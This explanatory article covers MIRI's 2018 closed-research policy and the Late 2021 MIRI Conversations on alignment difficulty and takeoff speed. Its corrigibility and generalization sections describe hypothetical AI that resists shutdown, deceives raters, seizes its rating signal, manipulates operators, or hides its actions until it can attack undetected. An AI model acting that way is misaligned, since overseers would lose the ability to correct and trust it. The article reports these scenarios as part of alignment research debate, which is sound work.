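# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations and the end of MIRI's closed research years

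## Why MIRI closed its research in 2018 and published its arguments in 2021

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs in which researchers from several organizations argued about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe and how suddenly it will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted them. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its current name in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, speaks in nearly all the logs. The participants mostly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alignment. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and the end of February 2022, after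 three years of keeping most of its research private.

### The 2018 policy

On Thanksgiving 2018, MIRI posted a long strategy document under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares. Soares (2018) announced that from then on MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

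MIRI's largest closed research program began in 2017 with ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. The resulting networks work, but nobody designed their internals, which are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation for optimization that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Staff tested their intuitions by writing code, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect the new algorithms to classify cat pictures any time soon, and he said MIRI would not share the technical details in the near future.

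His case for secrecy depended on his view of what the research was for. He called the goal "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that at ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but by twenty he could think about it clearly because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He believed that AI researchers were still confused in this way about concepts like "optimization" and "aiming", and that nobody could align a powerful system while that confusion remained.

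Several of the reasons he gave follow from this. Half-finished deconfusion is of little use to anyone else. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and physicists lost little by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to compress them into a few equations. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and Soares did not think they should. MIRI also felt it was in a hurry and preferred to spend its time on new results rather than on writing for outsiders.

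Another reason was to make researchers less inhibited in their thinking. MIRI staff knew that an insight about alignment might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and Soares reported that many of them flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. The policy let them have the idea first and worry about its safety later. The evidence for this benefit is thin, since it consists of researchers' own impressions, with no count of what the retreats produced.

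Soares said he was unsure how real the danger was, and he gave two analogies. Interval arithmetic, which computes an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, lets programmers control rounding errors but does not speed anything up. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Insights of that kind might hasten AGI, and MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find. Soares granted that the worry shrinks if deep learning is already close to AGI, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it, but he was unwilling to bet on short timelines. Progress since 2018 has come through deep learning, so in hindsight this worry was probably the weakest of his reasons.

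Soares acknowledged in the document that closed research would make it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new researchers, and that MIRI would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. Donors would have less information to go on. Outside researchers would lose any help they might have gotten from MIRI's insights, and secrecy would create social and logistical burdens. Soares planned to counter the harm to hiring, was not very worried about the loss to outsiders' progress, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He thought MIRI could accept the drawbacks of secrecy in 2018 because money was less scarce than before and other groups now did the outreach.

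Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organization in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the outlet that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences. One consequence was visible a year later, when MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He warned that he could not answer many questions about his technical work because it was not public.

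### The program fails

MIRI reported "steady progress" in December 2019, along with disappointment at the concrete results. A year later it dropped the program as its main focus. In MIRI's update (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress, which would make the work useless if AGI arrived first. Some of the program's staff left, some tried to rescue it and others moved to new experiments.

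After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other groups. They had no new approach yet, but they expected their next one to look unlike whatever was popular elsewhere.

The feared loss of funding had not happened by then. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. The effect of losing outside feedback is harder to judge. Soares could not tell which of three causes had made the project fail, and people outside MIRI could not help him find out because they had never seen the work. It is unclear whether their criticism would have saved the project.

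### A grim discussion in September 2021

The first sign that MIRI was starting to talk more openly was an online question session in early September 2021. Yudkowsky answered under his own name, while invited guests typed anonymously and even MIRI could not see who had written what. He told them at the start that MIRI might publish parts of the exchange, and it later released a partially redacted transcript.

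Yudkowsky told the guests that he considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought they could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning a development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong in a helpful direction. He said the problem was mainly technical rather than social. He thought even a few well-coordinated projects would not know how to align an AI strong enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one, and that group would be three months to two years behind.

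A guest wondered about stirring up public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky replied that this might cause some delay while losing a great deal of goodwill, that he did not see what the delay would be for, and that governments could easily turn the fear into a reason to build AGI first.

He was much keener on secrecy. The time left before AGI, he said, is a common resource, and researchers use it up by publishing, because publications bring them status and higher salaries. A result kept inside the company uses up the least time, followed by an announcement, a paper explaining the method, the code, and the trained model. He wanted AI companies, and DeepMind in particular, to let researchers withhold discoveries and still be promoted. He also wanted results kept from most colleagues, since a secret shared by 150 employees will leak in casual conversation. Companies would have to start early, because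 if they waited until AGI was obviously months away, nearly everything needed to build it would already be public.

### The logs

The main conversations began on September 5, within days of that session, and this time the speakers used their names. MIRI set up several channels on Discord, a chat platform, and Soares moderated the opening debate, between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Ngo had moved to OpenAI by the time the sequence page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* went up. The page's list of main participants also includes Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, the Open Philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky, the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI also took part.

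MIRI sorted the material into three parts, which overlap in time.

| Part | Main speakers | Dates of the chats (2021) | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ngo and Yudkowsky, later Christiano, Soares and Tallinn | September 5–20 | How hard alignment is |
| Two | Christiano and Yudkowsky, with Cotra and Shulman | September 20–October 2 | How suddenly AI will become powerful |
| Three | Ngo, Christiano and Shah, each with Yudkowsky | September 25–November 27 | Both |

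Part Two also contains two essays: a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky about forecasting AGI, dated October 19, and Karnofsky's reply of December 23.

MIRI edited the logs lightly. The preface to the first one, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, describes the transcripts as a complete record of the channels. MIRI fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, and moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered. It removed no substantive content apart from the names of people who did not want to appear. It also included the running summaries that Ngo and Soares had written in shared documents, with the objections that others had typed beside them.

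Those summaries led Yudkowsky to add a note at the top of the first log on November 6, asking readers not to describe anything as his "main" idea or "primary" argument. He explained that people have different sticking points, and that what he says changes drastically depending on whom he is talking to. He preferred summaries to report that he "replied that" something was so, because readers can observe his replies but can only guess how he ranks his arguments, and in his experience they often guess wrong. He also conceded that he looks evasive early on, because he had arrived with things he wanted to say and Ngo had arrived with questions.

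The first logs came out while the conversations were still going on. By November 25, Bensinger was pasting extracts from the public discussion of the second log into Shah and Yudkowsky's channel, and Christiano's last exchange with Yudkowsky continued for two days after that. The final log went up on February 28, 2022, and MIRI announced it the next day. A closing question session followed on March 2. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the post that hosted the session, lists Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo, Christiano and Shah as willing to answer questions.

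### Why publish?

MIRI's brief official explanation is that it left the transcripts raw "to provide a relatively unfiltered snapshot of some AI alignment debates". Yudkowsky gave a reason for the conversations themselves in his opening message to Ngo. He wrote that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that other people seemed not to think so, and that a question that important ought to be settled somehow.

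When the first log appeared, a reader asked why nothing like it had happened sooner. Bensinger, who according to his forum profile works in communications at MIRI and gives his own views unless he says otherwise, replied that MIRI had "mostly disappeared" from 2018 to 2020 to do research. He said leaders in effective altruism, the movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, had been eager to spend time comparing views, but MIRI had turned them down. By his account, MIRI felt it had already conveyed the easy parts of its outlook and wanted to spend its effort on research rather than on closing the remaining gaps. He was not sure why nobody had thought of publishing chat logs before.

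Another commenter said that such conversations often depend on details people are nervous about sharing in public, and guessed that perhaps MIRI now thought "credible public pessimism" was worth the risk of pointing at powerful ideas. The commenter introduced this with "I suspect MIRI now thinks", so it should not be taken as MIRI's own reason. It is also slightly at odds with what Yudkowsky had said in September about public fear. If the logs were meant to spread pessimism, they were probably aimed at other alignment researchers.

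Bensinger gave fuller reasons in 2022, after the logs were out. He wrote that MIRI was making a general push to share its models of the problem because it had become less sure which path would work and had come to think that survival was likelier if the wider community talked more candidly. Sharing also had fewer downsides than before, since Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research. In a later exchange, he defended rough argument because polish tends to hide the real causes of people's beliefs behind more respectable ones. He usually posted such comments without showing them to Yudkowsky or Soares.

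The simplest explanation is that MIRI kept a research program private to protect it, the program failed, and the two people at its center then had time to argue. The dates fit, and Bensinger's 2022 remark about their time supports it. But nobody at MIRI appears to have given that explanation in 2021, and it remains an inference.

### How closed, and how open

MIRI's nondisclosure policy was only a default, and it applied to research results. MIRI still published some theory while the policy was in force, including Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new mathematical account of agents, though MIRI warned in its 2020 update that the public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Most of the logs consist of opinions about strategy, which the policy had never covered, so publishing them did not mark the end of nondisclosure. Before the logs, MIRI had mostly stopped taking the time to explain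 those opinions.

The logs contain arguments, analogies and forecasts, but none of the Haskell code or the theory behind it. MIRI did not revoke the 2018 policy or promise to release the private results in either its index of the conversations or its announcement of the last one. The policy seems to have become less important without formally ending, as MIRI's leadership moved away from the research it was meant to protect and later, in 2023, toward public policy.

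Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about secrecy. He told the September guests that he had a few machine learning ideas he might try, but only with vetted people on projects that would never be published. In the logs, he and Ngo discussed what the first builders of AGI could do to stop anyone else from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's example was tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He said this was a stand-in for something else he had in mind, which was easier to align and also politically unacceptable, but he did not say what it was.

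## How hard alignment is: pivotal acts, consequentialism and corrigibility

Ngo opened the debate on September 5 by agreeing that people would find it very difficult to align AI systems of unlimited ability. He was still more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the alignment work by the time the problem got that hard. Yudkowsky answered with an argument about what the first builders of AGI would have to do for anyone to survive. In the first sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, it came out in roughly four steps:

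1. For somewhere between three months and two years, only a few groups will have AGI.
2. During that time, one of them must use its AGI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. Yudkowsky called this a pivotal act.
3. Every act strong enough to work requires an AI that searches over possible courses of events and outputs the ones that score high. Yudkowsky called this consequentialism, and he did not mean the ethical theory.
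4. A search that powerful is dangerous by default, and nobody is on course to learn how to make it safe in time.

Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected summaries that implied he thought alignment was impossible. He said people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he worried that they would have to succeed on their first dangerous attempt, with whatever methods they had by then.

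### The deadline and the pivotal act

Yudkowsky described the period of three months to two years as a best case, in which the few groups with AGI manage to hold back from making it as powerful as they can. He gave the range as a judgment, without deriving it. He thought that after this period too many people would have the code, and one of them would turn up its power too far. He reasoned that preventing this must take an AI well beyond human ability, since otherwise people could already do it. He used the machines that melt every GPU to illustrate the level of power required.

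Ngo was unsure how long the gap would be between roughly human-level AI and AI that could end humanity, and how governments would behave in the meantime. He also said that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that it assumes catastrophe unless somebody can name a way to prevent it, so anyone who is merely uncertain about the future loses the argument. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the framing, since he thought many people were optimistic because they expected less dangerous uses of AGI to be enough. They decided to stay on one subject, and Ngo accepted the framing for the sake of the debate.

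On September 8 Ngo proposed two pivotal acts. AI might help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI would contribute little to it. He classed sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align. He dismissed this second proposal too quickly, since a sound demonstration can change people's minds without manipulating them.

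On October 4, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to politics and compared AGI with nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined a pessimist in the 1930s predicting that thirty years after the first atomic bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their backyard, and admitted that he could not have refuted this at the time. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear control had gone surprisingly well, but pointed out that uranium is not available in every country, centrifuges are hard to build, and a bomb does not make its owner rich. He compared AGI to a device that pours out more gold the higher its owner turns it up, until at some unmarked setting it ignites the atmosphere. Ngo conceded that AI would be harder to control because it is so much more useful, but he expected people to find ways to influence its development as they learned how it worked.

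### Intelligence without ambition

Ngo's favored pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research, made by an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was less "agentic", meaning roughly that it had weaker large-scale motives and less ability to pursue them for long. He thought such systems could come first because people want power for particular evolutionary reasons. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and gained from dominating their tribes. Genes also cannot pass on what parents know, a limit he called the genomic bottleneck, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution favored brains that could learn nearly anything.

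A network trained on mathematics or science faces none of these pressures. Ngo argued that since evolution did very little to fit the brain for science, it should be considerably easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of skill at science than one equally skilled at taking over the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little agency and became incoherent in long texts. Similarly, a research AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at those but fail when left running for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

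Yudkowsky accepted the point about the bottleneck, but replied that people overestimate how separable such abilities are when they don't know what the abilities have in common. He gave the example of a system that drives red cars. Even if its builders never show it a blue car, whatever it learns about driving will work on blue cars too. They might be able to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. Similarly, natural selection rewarded people for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains were also able to build nuclear power plants. He was also wary of relying on a short memory. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, the small pieces into which such models divide text, and then coped with about 4,000.

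Yudkowsky thought these abilities had search in common. If R(x) is the predicted result of doing x, and S is a score for results, a consequentialist process looks, consciously or not, for an x that makes S(R(x)) high. A cat can catch mice from many starting positions, partly because past successes and failures have adjusted its brain, and Yudkowsky counted the whole cat as a "baby consequentialist". He also suggested imagining a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips, which would be dangerous despite having no mind.

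He expected training on difficult tasks to strengthen this kind of search, because a system whose actions undermine each other will fail. One example was an agent that trades five apples for something, sells it for two oranges and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up an apple short. He argued that training away such losses makes a system behave more as though it had consistent preferences.

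Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, he said, a "shallow" mind might be enough to save the world. It would have memorized a vast number of proof patterns and would search through them without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He would have made this the main line of research at once if he had known of a theorem whose proof could serve as a pivotal act, but he knew of none.

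He considered science more dangerous. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means planning for particular effects. The results also have to make sense to people rather than to a proof checker. He thought alignment research was even more dangerous, because the AI would need to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather have risked an AI that designed nanomachines. Ngo thought these were differences of degree, on a spectrum from physics equations that are close to pure mathematics to people running around in physical bodies.

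*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* took up the same idea in November. Yudkowsky complained that "AI that helps with alignment" sounds both safe and powerful only as long as nobody says what the AI does. Shah suggested that an AI assistant could give understandable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, so that developers could train on those cases. Yudkowsky said he had many ideas of this kind himself, but he expected better transparency to provide stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people, without providing a way to stop it. Shah pointed out that training on the bad cases does change the system. By then their disagreement had narrowed from whether AI could help at all to whether such methods would be enough.

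### The hypothetical planner

Ngo's most careful attempt to separate planning from pursuing goals was to imagine a system that takes a situation and a goal as inputs and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. Its operators might describe only imaginary situations. Each plan would still be consequentialist, because carrying it out in the situation described would achieve its goal, but the system would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world.

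Yudkowsky conceded that one could coherently set out to build this, and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce it. Natural selection rewarded people only for passing on their genes, but they came to care about many other things, and a system trained on imaginary problems might likewise come to care about more than those problems. A plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imaginary situation might also do the same to the real operators.

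If someone then types in a description of the real world, the planner produces a plan that works on real people and real laboratories, even though nothing inside it has changed. Yudkowsky called this version the "big old dangerous consequentialist" that people had been afraid of from the start. He concluded that the danger had always been in the structure of planning, and that caring about the real world was not a separate part that builders could leave out.

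Soares objected, on behalf of future readers, that the planner only describes plans, while the frightening kind of AI carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference but said that a single line of code could remove it. He had already argued that having a person in between adds little safety. In his view, if an AI designs nanomachines, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or somebody retypes them into an email.

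Ngo then suggested letting the planner output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky said he could write a perfectly safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that a useful plan would be one people could not have thought of, and that finding it would take the dangerous kind of work. Ngo asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

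Shah had taken this to mean that any plan for building nanosystems is dangerous no matter who wrote it, which he thought was plainly false if the author meant well. By the end of his conversation with Yudkowsky, he took it to mean that a badly aimed AI could choose a plan that convinces its readers and still kills them. Soares told them both that if somebody really had a powerful system that only produced plans for a given goal and left people able to correct course, most of the problem would be solved. He thought the hard part was aiming the system. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on people to catch dangerous plans by reading them, but it gives no reason to expect the planner to have the wrong aim.

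### One abstraction and its predictions

Ngo's broadest objection was that Yudkowsky trusted a single abstraction too much, and had done so before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version then improves it further. AI then advanced a great deal without it, mostly through larger networks and more computing power. When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this on September 14, Yudkowsky called his focus on it a real forecasting mistake. He said his argument about self-improvement had been sound, but something more boring had happened first. Ngo saw this as a reason for caution, because something else might also happen before AI became strongly consequentialist.

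Ngo asked for successful advance predictions from expected utility theory, the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism. The theory describes an agent that multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions look like common sense, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, that person will look for another. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, but that we still have to guess even with so little evidence.

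Ngo objected to Yudkowsky's confidence, not to guessing itself, since people have often overrated theories that fit the known facts beautifully. He had the better of this exchange. Capable agents plausibly do weigh outcomes, but this does not determine how much useful work a trained network can do before it becomes such an agent. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some surprise of the kind Yudkowsky called a "miracle" would save humanity, Yudkowsky would say only that he put it below 10%, largely because people were not prepared to take advantage of one.

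### Obedience, the off switch and the laser

Yudkowsky expected the first attempts at alignment to contain mistakes, so he wanted AI to be corrigible, that is, not to resist when people correct it or shut it down. He and Soares called corrigibility "unnatural", meaning that it conflicts with the habits that make an AI good at reaching goals.

Ngo doubted this. He thought obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips, the standard example of a pointless objective for a superintelligence. If developers rewarded an AI for obedience across a large amount of data, he expected its drive to obey to become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People do override that instinct, but he considered obedience of that strength a good start.

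Yudkowsky replied that optimizing heavily for one thing tends to produce a desire for other things that correlated with it during training. Even without that problem, he thought a desire for paperclips would be easier to instill than obedience. An agent with a simple goal can work out whatever complicated behavior the world requires, whereas an agent that follows rules needs a rule for every complication, which is why a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Ngo agreed about the regulations but had meant obedience as a high-level goal, which an agent could pursue as flexibly as any other. They stopped there for the night, and when they resumed Ngo suggested starting from a different point, so Yudkowsky never gave his full answer.

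A shutdown button illustrates the conflict more precisely. Suppose an AI expects a score of *a* if it keeps working and *b* if somebody presses the button. It gains by keeping people away from the button if *a* is larger, and by getting them to press it if *b* is larger. Developers could try to keep the two scores equal, but Soares reported that attempts to reconcile corrigibility with ordinary goal-seeking had produced other defects, such as an AI that would bet at absurd odds that nobody was going to shut it down. MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, but failed to do so.

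Soares summed up the difficulty with an analogy that Yudkowsky liked. A plan that reliably reaches a distant goal is like a laser that has to hit a small, faraway target, refocusing when there is fog and changing direction when there are mirrors in the way. In this analogy, shutting an AI down scatters the beam, and giving it a different goal puts up a mirror. The AI's builders want it to overcome every obstacle except these two. Soares added that the mathematics of consistent preferences implies that a successful plan must have some target, but does not determine which one.

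The analogy explains why an AI would not be corrigible by default. The evidence that corrigibility is extremely hard to add is weaker, and consists mainly of failed attempts by MIRI and its workshop guests. Shah offered a possible counterexample, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI does not know its goal and learns it by observing people, so it has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that the AI defers to people only while it still has something to learn from them. Once it is confident, it will no longer let anyone turn it off, even if it has learned the wrong goal, which is the case corrigibility is supposed to protect against. Shah accepted that this was not corrigibility in MIRI's sense. He maintained that an AI could learn what people want while pursuing a goal consistently, and Yudkowsky agreed.

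### Why good behavior might not carry over

Shah and Yudkowsky then imagined a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games and plans its moves. This version has also learned from text, images and robots. It writes replies to tweets and emails, and people rate the replies. At this stage it is too weak to do serious harm or fool the raters. Later its developers give it a task ambitious enough to count as a pivotal act, such as building nanosystems.

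Yudkowsky expected the AI's skill at pursuing goals to carry over to the new task and its corrigibility to fail. Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety, but no strong reason to expect disaster. Soares's explanation was that every problem in training rewards patterns of thought that help with problems in general. He said those patterns are simple, whereas human values are complicated and not contained in the tasks themselves. Shah replied that text from the internet contains a lot about human values, and that training on human ratings is not far removed from them.

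Shah thought Yudkowsky was skipping a step. He agreed that a powerful AI with a bad goal would remove people who stood in its way, much as a player of *Super Mario Bros.* stomps on an enemy, but he wanted to know why the goal would be bad. When he asked, he often got another description of how dangerous an AI with a bad goal would be, and he called this circular. Yudkowsky was unhappy that the log stopped with the question unanswered, and later wrote a reply.

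His first reason was that training selects for goals that happen to produce good scores under training conditions, and those goals can diverge from what the developers wanted when conditions change. He again used the example of humans, who build Moon rockets without caring much about how many copies of their genes they leave behind. His second reason was that the ratings themselves are wrong, because they record the judgments of error-prone people, which differ systematically from what is good. An AI that learned perfectly what produces high ratings would learn that it can get them by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating signal.

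This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't settle the probabilities. Shah had already listed similar arguments and said he understood them but didn't necessarily agree. He thought an AGI might well have learned human concepts before anyone trained it on ratings, so that training would only have to connect it to the right ones. He also hoped that people working with AI assistants could catch deception that people alone would miss. Shah, Yudkowsky and Soares also disagreed about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Shah suspected that the other two were so confident because they thought such systems would reveal almost nothing about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said early failures do teach something, but often only that the problem is harder than people had hoped. He compared optimistic researchers to engineers who expect a new rocket to fly unless something unusual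 goes wrong, when rockets tend to explode unless their builders get everything right. Ngo wrote on November 12 that his own debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be.

### What the theorem proofs of 2026 add

In a discussion with Yudkowsky in October 2021, Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like the board game Go, which AI had mastered without deep general intelligence. In an essay the week before, he had argued, according to MIRI's summary, that narrow AI would become superhuman at many types of scientific research. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models had proved theorems that had been open for years.

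The proofs support the part of his case about timing, because AI can now do original intellectual work at a very high level while people are still around to use and study it. Yudkowsky had told Shah that he did not expect large models trained on text to reason about engineering like a smart human before the world ended. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence against that view, because he was talking about engineering and allowed that modest design changes could change his expectation.

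It is a poor test of their main disagreement, because both expected mathematics to be comparatively easy. Yudkowsky said in October that he too thought mathematics was shallower than science, and that he would be astonished if keeping up with advanced mathematics were harder than developing nanotechnology. The systems that found the proofs also differ from the mind Ngo had pictured, which understood mathematics and perhaps some other sciences better than people do, and little else. General-purpose models acquired their mathematical skill along with many other abilities, which fits the story of the red and blue cars at least as well.

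Mathematics also has the advantage that a proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone having to trust the system that proved it. Ngo's plan depends on AI that proposes ways to align more powerful AI, and no comparable program can check whether those proposals will work.

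## How suddenly AI will become powerful: takeoff speeds and forecasts

Ngo hoped that AI would do most of the alignment work before it could overpower people. This required a period, preferably of years, in which AI is very useful and still controllable. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether there would be such a period during takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more powerful than people. Christiano expected a soft takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over several years before it reaches its full power. Yudkowsky expected AI's effect on the world to be abrupt. He thought the last stretch might take two hours or two years, and that people would see little sign of it in the economy beforehand.

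### A test for soft takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano called takeoff soft if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in the chat, and Christiano joined him that evening.

World output was growing by 3 to 4% a year at the time, so it took about twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and doubling in one year requires 100%. Growth of 10, 15, 25 and 40% in successive years, followed by a year of 100%, would pass the test. Three years of 4% growth followed by a year of 100% would fail because, although output would more than double over those four years, they would include the one-year doubling rather than end before it.

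Christiano argued that a soft takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner, because weaker systems are already changing the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky found this misleading, since people who expect a soft takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later. A soft takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. In one of Christiano's scenarios, AI's output doubles every year until AI takes over the research, and the next two doublings take six months and three months. If the doubling time kept halving, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a single year.

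A slow takeoff is not necessarily safe. Christiano believed the basic danger of misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, though he thought a fast takeoff made advance preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die whether takeoff was slow or fast.

### The argument from competition

Christiano based his argument on how investors behave. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain sum to its builders, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half that sum on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. The same reasoning applies to the version before that. He concluded that by the time anyone can build the most dangerous system, they will be competing with an industry that has invested trillions of dollars, and slightly worse systems will already be in use.

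Christiano accepted that sudden jumps happen, but thought they happen mostly where few people have been trying. His example was Go, where a large company had just taken over from individual programmers and small teams when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When he discussed the case again with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week later, he estimated that DeepMind's improved Go program was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He expected fewer such leaps in crowded fields, where people have already found the easy improvements.

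This led Christiano to say that within a few years he would be very surprised if any single idea helped more than quadrupling computing power. He then looked up the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It reported translation results that older designs would have needed roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation to match. The gain was larger than he had expected, and he counted it as evidence against his view, but he still thought such gains would shrink as the field grew.

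### Missing pieces, thresholds and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable or have even a tenth of the effect. As an example, he knew of no cryptocurrency that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

Yudkowsky also thought that small improvements could push AI past a threshold, as in a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size, the number grows by about the same factor. He expected something similar when AI becomes good enough to improve AI. He added that an AI able to hide only 95% of its actions would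 wait to attack until it was certain it could hide all of them, so people might see no small attack before the large one.

Yudkowsky returned several times to the step from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are very similar even though chimpanzees have not gotten a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. He also thought the human brain differed from the chimpanzee's mainly in size. Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman suggested that intelligence is less useful to animals that lack hands or eat grass, which would explain why elephants gained little from having more of it.

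Cotra asked whether the brain's algorithms had improved greatly between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his model strongly implied that they had improved since the dinosaurs, but did not require a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans in the same way. His answer weakens human evolution as evidence that AGI needs insights we lack, because if enlarging a good design was enough to produce humans, enlarging neural networks might be enough to produce AGI. Human evolution is still a good example of a sudden effect, because humans took over the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards, whatever changed in their brains.

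Cotra also narrowed down the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky by asking how long a given AI would need to "foom", or improve itself to superintelligence, without human help. GPT-3 would never manage it, but some later system would. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the first such system to need only a short time, while Christiano expected it to need a long time and its successors to need less and less. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

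World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep AI's effect on the economy small until AI could bypass governments. He noted that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. Cotra replied that AI could produce large gains in chip design, manufacturing and shipping, which regulators mostly leave alone. She was probably right about those industries, but Yudkowsky's objection to the measure holds, because if governments banned nearly every use of AI, a takeoff could count as hard by that measure even though the technology had improved in small steps.

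### Was the Wright Flyer a jump?

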